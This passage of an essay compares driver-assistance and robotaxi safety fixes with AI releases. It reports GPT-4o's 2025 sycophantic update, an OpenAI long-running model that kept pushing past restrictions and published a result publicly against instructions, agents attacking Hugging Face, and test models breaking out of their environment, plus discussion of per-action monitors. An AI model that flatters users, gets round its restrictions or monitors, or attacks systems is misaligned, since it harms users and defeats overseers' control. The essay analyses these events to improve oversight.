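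The judgments were subjective, though the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo. Almost half of the cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to be hurt. Waymo responds that air bags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and its air-bag crashes were down by about as much as its injury crashes.

The two studies use very different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS researchers' is 1.27. Waymo adjusted for unreported crashes and for its cars being concentrated in the busiest districts, while the researchers used the whole urban area. Waymo's cars did better than both baselines, so the choice of baseline affects how large the benefit is more than whether there is one. An insurance study by Swiss Re with Waymo accounted for the age of the cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had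 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in recent models, almost the same as the 92 percent reduction compared with drivers in general.

Waymo therefore has much stronger evidence than Tesla that its cars are safer than human drivers. It is less clear whether they became safer through use. Waymo combines data from all its software versions because splitting them would leave fewer crashes to compare. In the IIHS data, its rate fell from 1.75 police-reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while the human rate barely changed. But these rates are based on 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, so the fall could be due to chance, and the mix of cities also changed. Teoh and colleagues noted that studies of earlier versions had found rates 64 and 55 percent below those of human drivers. They concluded that Waymo was maintaining its level of safety as it expanded,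 which is an achievement because new areas bring new hazards.

A good average can also hide a persistent fault. The Waymo cars that entered the construction closure on US 101 hit nobody, so those incidents would not appear in an injury rate even if the two analyses covered freeways, which neither does.

No crash rate is available for other robotaxi companies. The IIHS researchers identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and ten involving Zoox, but neither company had published the mileage needed to calculate one. David Harkey, the institute's president, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data collection system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale ...".

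## AI releases corrected after failures in use

Chatbots have no equivalent of a crash rate per mile, so outsiders mostly depend on AI developers' own accounts to learn whether the developers correct their failures. OpenAI has described two cases in some detail. In 2025 it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and in 2026 it suspended staff access to an unreleased model that had ignored restrictions. The five questions asked about cars apply to both cases.

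### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

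OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

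The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that people in the trial were also more likely to come back daily, a measure the product team had come to treat as important. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version felt off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and released it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its own rules for the model discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic, a rival developer, had built such a test in 2022.

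The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. If they were right, the company overruled a more specific objection than it later admitted.

Users noticed the problem almost immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted.

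OpenAI called the release "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests, to announce even subtle updates, and in some cases to let volunteers try a new version first. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behavior, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions.

### The problem in the restored version

The company withdrew the release quickly, as Tesla had done with a faulty FSD version in October 2021. Both companies had an earlier version to return to, and ordinary users could see both faults.

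But the March version that OpenAI had just restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this problem, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. The company did not want to go back further and lose improvements in math, science and coding. Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no one else had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence campaigns, but not yet for signs of distress.

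A more thorough correction came in August 2025 with GPT-5, a new default model that flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. In October, psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found a significant improvement. The substantial correction therefore came about five months after the first warnings, and independent evidence that it helped came after about seven.

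Some users complained that the new model was cold. In October, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would give people more choice over ChatGPT's personality. That month, in a message that linked to a goal of raising daily use by 5 percent by the end of the year, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. Tesla faced similar pressure when drivers complained about warnings to hold the wheel. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not show that GPT-5 became more flattering as a result, but a company that measures success by how often people return has a continuing reason to relax such a correction.

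### Lawsuits over slower harm

The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, weeks before the faulty update, and took his own life in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

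More suits followed, and in February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. *Case Update*, by the Tech Justice Law Project, a group that brings such cases, traces the coordinated suits to GPT-4o. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that there were 33 suits by December 1, including one from a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son had died. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* said the families were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible. No court appears to have decided by early December whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

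Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and cite its models' flattery as evidence that it tried to make users dependent.

These are allegations, and causes are hard to establish when a person was already unwell. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, but the estimate doesn't show how many.

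The cases suggest why OpenAI corrected the embarrassing failure much faster than the dangerous one. Anyone could see that ChatGPT was wrong to praise a bad business plan, and could post the exchange online. But a person who becomes delusional over several weeks does so in private, and may give the chatbot a thumbs-up for agreeing. Drivers who gradually stop watching the road are similarly unlikely to report their inattention as a fault in the system.

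### A long-running model corrected before public release

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes the second case, which involved a model built to work unaided for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. OpenAI at first allowed only limited internal use and monitored what the model did.

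Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This model often kept trying and sometimes got past it. Once it posted a result on a public site despite instructions to share it only within the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but outside researchers had already seen the result and were building on it. The harm was slight, but restricting the model to internal use had not prevented it from having effects outside the company.

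OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior. Many of the usual safeguards also check one action at a time, so they can miss a long series of actions that each look acceptable but together lead to a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and has reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

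| Question | Flattering update | Long-running model |
|---|---|---|
| When did the failure first become known? | First signs in March 2025, in users' emails | During internal use, on a date OpenAI did not give |
| What prompted the fix? | Public complaints | OpenAI's monitoring of its staff's use |
| How long did it take? | Five days to withdraw the update, about five months to replace the model | Unknown |
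| Who checked the fix? | OpenAI, then researchers at Stanford and MIT | OpenAI |
| Did the failure come back? | The restored version also flattered users | Only low-severity cases, by OpenAI's account |

OpenAI presents the second case as support for iterative deployment, and it is a good example of the method. The company found the failures while few people had access, stopped, and changed the model before letting anyone use it again. But all of this happened before public release, so the case is more like a robotaxi company testing with specialists aboard than Tesla sending unfinished software to its customers. It supports small, supervised trials but provides little evidence about what the public should have to put up with.

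The evidence that the fix worked is also thin. OpenAI gave no figures for how many unwanted actions the safeguards caught or missed. Replaying old failures can show that those failures are less likely to recur, but not how the model will behave in new situations. OpenAI has since adjusted the monitor to interrupt less often, and says it did so without weakening the safeguards. As with automatic braking, reducing false alarms could also mean missing more problems.

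### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI paused the long-running model after it misbehaved. In March 2025, a public disagreement arose over whether iterative deployment also allows a developer to hold back before there is evidence of harm. OpenAI had just attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its old expectation of a sudden jump to very capable AI.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in the GPT-2 release and rejected this history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his argument that the release was itself iterative deployment. He said that OpenAI put the model out in stages and shared what it learned at each one, and that none of its caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. He worried that the new account set up a "burden of proof" under which people with concerns would need overwhelming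 evidence of imminent danger, and that the company would otherwise "just keep shipping".

Many academics said in 2019 that OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Later events don't easily show who was right, because little harm after a staged release could mean that the danger was small or that the stages gave people time to prepare.

OpenAI agrees in principle with Brundage that caution can come first. The statement he criticized includes the line "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize". But OpenAI's conduct soon supported his criticism better than GPT-2 had. Seven weeks after Nolan's article, the company released the flattering update despite its testers' doubts, because those doubts were subjective and the numbers were good. The burden of proof was on the testers, and they couldn't meet it. OpenAI later promised to block releases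 over such doubts, which shifts the burden toward the people who want to release. When California suspends a robotaxi company's permit, it similarly puts the burden of proof on the company.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and small changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ a lot from the old ones. Tests designed for the long-running model's predecessors missed what it did, which supports his point. But even an update expected to be small can cause problems, since OpenAI had expected the flattering update to be fairly subtle. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected that gradual release can expose the public to harmful behavior before the developer has dealt with it.

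### How users' choices shape later models

A release can also change a developer's next model without anyone intending it. People publish a model's output online, and developers collect it with other web text to train the next model. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5's training data included text people had produced with GPT-3. People mostly share the outputs they like, so they in effect choose what the next model learns from.

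The researchers imitated this process with a small language model and three kinds of planning puzzle, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, with 1,000 puzzles of each kind. The model attempted every puzzle, and a program standing in for users kept only the correct solutions. When a puzzle had several correct solutions, the program kept the shortest. The researchers trained the next version on these solutions and those kept from earlier rounds. After five rounds, the model solved roughly three times as many puzzles of two kinds and five times as many of the third. Later versions also found longer plans than the original model had.

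Corrêa and colleagues proved that this kind of selection amounts to reinforcement learning. In a standard method called REINFORCE, the training step is an average of

*R* × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)

where π(*y* | *x*) is the model's probability of giving answer *y* to task *x*, the gradient ∇ is the direction of change that would make that answer more likely, and *R* is the reward. Suppose *R* is 1 for an answer that somebody keeps and 0 for one that nobody keeps. The discarded answers then drop out of the average, and what remains pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary training on the kept answers. Users have supplied a reward, although nobody wrote it down or checked it.

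In the experiment this was only beneficial, because the program rewarded correct plans. The researchers warn that real users' preferences could work against a model's safety training, but they did not test that. The flattering update is indirect evidence for the concern, since OpenAI deliberately used users' approval in training and the resulting model flattered them. OpenAI could identify that signal and withdraw the update, but the influence of millions of agreeable answers that people had posted online would be much harder to find and remove.

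Carmakers have more control over this, because their engineers choose the training recordings and can leave out a manoeuvre that drivers enjoy but shouldn't make.

### Outside checks in December 2026

OpenAI wrote both accounts itself. It became clearer what outsiders can add after OpenAI models under test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible. OpenAI found the first evidence on July 20, the day it published its account of the long-running model. It later paused some training for two weeks, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

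OpenAI asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that about 700 AI agents had taken part, when people had believed it was one or two. They also corrected the usual explanation of what the agents had been trying to achieve. But *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that only three investigators had six days to work through more than a thousand long records. OpenAI decided which period they could examine and did not let them use the unreleased model behind most of the activity. To analyze the records, they had to rely heavily on another OpenAI model that had been involved in the attack.

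State laws now require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report serious safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act, starting January 1, 2027, will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In New York, a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Such reports can establish that a failure happened and when, a detail OpenAI did not give for the first failures of its long-running model. NHTSA's crash-reporting order provides the same information for cars, but its history suggests that reports alone will not show whether a correction worked. The laws may also miss a failure like the flattering update, which harmed people one at a time and did not look like an emergency.

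Evaluators who work inside a company can see more. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees and compared them to bank examiners. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Such evaluators could check the figures that OpenAI left out of its July account, and do so before a model reaches the public. But both arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators in the Hugging Face case, argued that outsiders should not have to rely on companies volunteering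 to bring them in.

Anthropic's delays of November 2026 were its own decision, so they are not really an outside check. The company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic did not wait for a failure, which is the kind of caution Brundage defended. But *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

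Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. The timing is sensible because OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in this kind of internal use. The value of the wait will depend on whether anyone uses it to look for failures, which METR's staff inside the company could do.

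## When learning from deployment worked and when it did not

Holding a model back for a few weeks gives its developer time to look for failures, but carmakers often had years and still did not produce a working fix. The table lists answers to the five questions for the main cases, including the two from OpenAI.

| Failure | First known | What prompted the fix | Time to fix | Who checked it | Did it come back? |
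|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot: crossing trucks | Tests reported in 2011 | A publicized death | No confirmed fix | Nobody outside Tesla | Yes, in 2019 and 2023 |
| Autopilot: inattentive drivers | Developers' worries in 2015 | Deaths, then NHTSA | No confirmed fix | NHTSA, unfinished | Yes, within months of the 2023 recall |
| FSD: false braking after one update | October 2021 | Customers' reports | About two days | Tesla | No known case |
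| Tesla: false braking without radar | November 2021 | Customers' complaints | About two years, judging by complaints | NHTSA, with no published rate per mile | Rarely |
| FSD: rolling stops | At release, October 2020 | NHTSA | 15 months | No published check | Related stop-sign errors by 2023 |
| FSD: errors in turn-only lanes | By January 2023 | NHTSA | No confirmed fix | NHTSA, unfinished | Yes, by 2025 |
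| FSD: poor visibility | Before release; first listed death in November 2023 | Unclear | No confirmed fix | NHTSA, unfinished | More crashes under review |
| BlueCruise: stopped cars | During design | No fix known | No confirmed fix | NHTSA, unfinished | Yes, eight days after the San Antonio crash |
| Uber: people crossing away from crosswalks | During test drives before March 2018 | A publicized death | About nine months | Uber | No known case |
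| Cruise: moving after a collision | October 2023 | California's DMV | One month to an unproven update | Cruise | Unknown; the program closed |
| Waymo: closed freeways | 2026 | Repeated incidents, then the DMV | No confirmed fix | DMV, unfinished | Yes, after five months |
| ChatGPT: flattery | March 2025 | Public complaints | About five months | Stanford and MIT researchers | Yes, in the restored version |
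| OpenAI's long-running model | During internal use | OpenAI's monitoring | Unknown | OpenAI | Only in low-severity cases |

In six of the eleven car cases, nobody has publicly confirmed a fix. The share without a confirmed fix is probably lower for driving software in general, because investigators and journalists concentrate on faults that persist. The last column also involves some judgment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many as an unsolved problem.

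### What prompted the car fixes

The next table counts 16 corrections to cars by what seems to have prompted them. It leaves out changes that relaxed a safeguard. It lists only one trigger for each correction, and several of these are inferred from timing.

| Trigger | Fixes | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | 8 | Tesla's flashing-light patch, rolling-stop recall, FSD recall, Autopilot recall, hydroplaning and turn-lane updates (counted as one) and remote-driving updates; Cruise's recall; Waymo's November 2026 recalls |
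| Publicity after a crash | 3 | Tesla's 2016 update and June 2018 warnings; Uber's changes |
| Customers | 2 | Tesla's two corrections for false braking |
| Company data | 0 | |
| Courts | 0 | |
| Unclear | 3 | Tesla's 2024 visibility update and its action at the Joppa junction; Waymo's June 2026 recall |

Half of the fixes followed pressure from a regulator, but regulators often acted on problems that other people had noticed. Owners' complaints led NHTSA to investigate false braking, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). The agency's review of robotaxis in school zones began with a petition that included three video links. Courts may yet have an effect, but Tesla introduced week-long suspensions well before the Benavides verdict.

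The zero for company data is the least reliable number in the table. If Tesla's engineers find a fault in shadow mode and correct it in the next version, there may be no public record of it, whereas a recall always leaves one. The tally therefore exaggerates regulators' role, and nobody outside the companies can say by how much. Even the hydroplaning and turn-lane updates are on the list only because NHTSA mentioned them in a letter. The tally does support the narrower conclusion that, for the faults that killed people or drew an investigation, there is no public example of a carmaker finding the problem in its own data and fixing it before outsiders intervened.

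### Noticing a failure and having a reason to fix it

A developer first has to notice a failure and trace it to its own system. Tesla did this overnight when its cars braked falsely in October 2021. Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA questioned during its Autopilot investigation relied mainly on customers to file a claim after a crash, which is much slower. Ford's case suggests that detection is not enough. Its customers reported that cruise control had not reacted to stopped cars, but its engineers had designed it that way. Some Tesla owners who complained about FSD and red lights said the company had neither solved the problem nor acknowledged it, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025).

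Iterative deployment works better when early failures are mild and reversible. Tesla's feature for moving a car remotely was involved in 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, but Electrek reported that almost all the crashes caused only minor property damage. Tesla could therefore improve the feature over several updates while it did little harm. Uber's experience suggests that a company can also learn from a terrible failure, since it appears to have repaired its software within nine months after one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg. Mild failures reduce the harm to the public while a company learns, but they don't guarantee that it will learn.

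Commercial interest explains much of what Tesla fixed, since its customers wanted less false braking but not stricter driver monitoring. Rolling stops are an exception. Tesla removed the feature after NHTSA objected, with no known complaints from customers, so a regulator can prompt a change that customers haven't asked for.

### Stopping use, repairing the cause and checking the repair

Somebody also needs the power to halt use while engineers work on a fix. A halt protects people while it lasts, but the next version may be no better. Cruise's driverless cars were off the road when it issued its update, so none of them could drag another person before then. Waymo also paused its freeway rides, but its cars drove into another closure after the rides resumed.

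The flashing-light patch is the best evidence that a fix should address a shared cause, because even a perfect version would not have prevented most frontal collisions. The Autopilot recall was aimed at the shared cause, but crashes continued after it, which shows that a fix can have the right target and still be too weak.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of failure in software produced by AI agents, and the same distinctions fit cars. A program may break its written requirements, the requirements may omit something people want, or the tests may misrepresent the world in which the program will run. Mobileye's collection of images showed vehicles from behind, so it misrepresented a road with crossing trucks. Ford's software met Ford's requirements, but these did not include slowing for stopped cars when travelling at high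 speed. Further testing against those requirements would have found nothing wrong, so Ford would have had to change them.

An outside check can expose a weak repair. NHTSA did not test Tesla's 2016 update, and new Teslas still had the problem in 2019. The agency did follow up on the 2023 recall and was questioning the remedy within months. But a poor check can mislead people. When NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation, CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Closes Investigation into Tesla AutoPilot Crash* (2017) reported to the repair trade that the agency had found no defect trend and that crash rates had fallen 40 percent. That figure is disputed, and anyone who relied on it was worse informed than someone who knew the update was untested.

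Ford's crashes are also evidence that learning from deployment depends on lessons reaching other companies, because Ford repeated a failure that investigators had described at length in Tesla's cars. General Motors, however, designed Super Cruise's safeguards before the NTSB recommended them, so a careful company can sometimes develop safeguards without learning from a rival's accidents.

### When a release grows faster than the fixes

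The remaining condition is that exposure should grow no faster than the developer corrects failures. FSD's errors in turn-only lanes support this condition, because they continued after a recall, and by then many more cars had the software. Waymo's record is evidence against it, at least for ordinary crashes, because its crash rate did not rise as it expanded.

A simple formula shows why size matters:

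*H* = *h* × *u* × *m*

Here *H* is the expected number of harmful events before a fix, *h* is the number of harmful events per use, *u* is the number of uses per month, and *m* is the number of months until the fix works. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Small release | Large release |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events per use (*h*) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Uses per month (*u*) | 10 million | 100 million |
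| Months to fix (*m*) | 6 | 3 |
| Expected harmful events (*H*) | 60 | 300 |

The larger release halves the time to fix but still causes five times as much harm as the smaller one. Its developer would need a working fix in about 18 days to limit the harm to the smaller release's level.

A larger release reveals failures sooner, as its supporters can point out, but it does not speed up the repair, so more harmful events occur while engineers work on it. Suppose engineers need to see 30 harmful events before they recognize a pattern, and then take three months to write and test a correction. In the small release, the first 30 events take three months to occur and another 30 happen during the repair, for a total of 60. In the large release, the first 30 occur in about nine days, but 300 more happen during the repair, for a total of 330.

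The formula leaves out benefits. If a system also prevents harm, as RAND assumed self-driving cars would, a small release prevents less of it than a large one. The formula also counts every event as equally bad, which is a poor assumption when one failure in a thousand could be a catastrophe.

### Reporting near misses

Engineers may be able to learn from near misses instead of waiting for harm. If the example had ten near misses for every harmful event, and engineers heard about all of them, they would have 30 reports after three harmful events. The total number of harmful events would fall from 60 to 33 in the small release, but only from 330 to 303 in the large one, because most of the harm there happens during the repair. Near-miss reporting therefore works best alongside a limited release.

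Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to a system in which NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents for the US aviation regulator. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal to improve the EU AI Act's reporting rules by separating reports from legal liability and having an independent body investigate incidents, as aviation does. The proposal addresses a real problem, because staff who fear a shutdown have a reason to play down a crash.

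According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted system for near misses, and the law is inconsistent about them. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 also covers some events that have hurt nobody. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted California's definition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) now assesses countries partly on whether their reporting rules explicitly cover near misses.

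Automated monitoring cannot replace reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends making reports easy to submit, protecting people who escalate a concern, and setting up a routine to turn reports into new tests and policies. The routine may be the hardest of these to get right. OpenAI went ahead with its April 2025 release even though its testers had voiced doubts.

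NHTSA has declined to collect near-miss reports on cars, and such reports do have drawbacks. A near miss is harder to define than a crash, and a company that looks for them carefully will seem more dangerous than one that doesn't. Confidentiality can also go too far, as in Tesla's redacted crash reports, where it covers the facts of the event. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that public databases of AI incidents draw on news articles, while developers hold the detailed records. A better system would conceal who made a report but publish what happened, which version was running and what the company changed.

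### Releasing in stages

Krentsel and colleagues propose that developers widen a release only as the evidence improves:

1. Engineers replay recorded situations and run simulations.
2. The new version runs in shadow mode, without affecting users.
3. A small group of users receives it.
4. The developer extends it gradually to everyone, with automatic health checks and a rollback that engineers have already tested.

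Before the third and fourth stages, engineers can also cause faults on purpose to see whether they can contain them. Kasneci and Kasneci add that the developer should tie the criteria for stopping to concrete failure thresholds. If the developer sets these criteria in advance, people with doubts don't have to persuade others to stop a release at the last minute despite good usage figures.

Tesla already uses a version of most of these stages. In October 2021 it had to switch off emergency braking in some cars, which shows why engineers should rehearse a rollback. A rollback also brings back any flaws in the earlier version, as OpenAI found in April 2025. Tesla has told NHTSA that it will expand its Cybercab service gradually, but NHTSA's summary of the plan includes no safety results that Tesla must achieve before adding cars or cities.

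### Applying the conditions to AI releases

Frequent, visible errors are the easiest to learn about from deployment. If a chatbot gives obviously wrong answers or praises absurd business plans, a small release is enough to expose the fault, users complain within hours, and the developer is embarrassed. Iterative deployment is a reasonable strategy for such errors, as long as the developer keeps a sound earlier version to return to.

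Rare, severe misuse meets few of the conditions for learning from deployment. Someone who gets help with a cyberattack will not complain about it, and a limited trial will probably not include such a person. If, for illustration, one use in a million were harmful, a trial of 100,000 uses would have about a 90 percent chance of showing no harm. Real failures can be almost as hard to find. Krentsel and colleagues describe Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which found three in which Claude models had reached the internet through a faulty test environment and entered other organizations' systems. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had a 98 percent chance of missing all three. For such dangers, developers need to try to provoke the failure before release and limit who gets access. They can still learn something from deployment by studying blocked attempts at misuse, which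 are near misses.

Slow harm to users is also difficult to learn from because trust can grow faster than evidence of failure. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a "calibration debt" that builds up when people rely on a system more than its reliability justifies. Each satisfactory use adds to their trust, and serious failures are too rare to correct it. Autopilot drivers who stopped watching the road fit this description well. A trial has to last longer than the harm takes to develop, so two weeks of favorable ratings are little evidence about delusions that grow over two months. Developers would need to follow willing users for much longer and measure something other than whether they liked the answers.

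An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can fix a failure much faster than a carmaker can, because it can withdraw the model from everyone at once. OpenAI replaced the flattering update in about a day, whereas Tesla was still installing its Autopilot remedy in the last few cars two years after the recall. But withdrawing a model does not undo what it has already done, such as publishing a result or breaking into another company's systems.

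The answer does not work for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall these parameters once they are public, and that the developer cannot make users install a correction. Websites that host the files can remove them, which stops many casual misusers but not a determined one who already has a copy. For such copies, the number of months to fix in the formula has no upper limit. Open release lets more researchers study a model and find its flaws, but the developer may no longer be able to correct those flaws in every copy. Bengio and colleagues describe two precautions that come early enough: giving auditors full access before publication, and releasing the model to progressively larger groups. They also report that removing harmful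 material from the training data can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defenses added afterwards.
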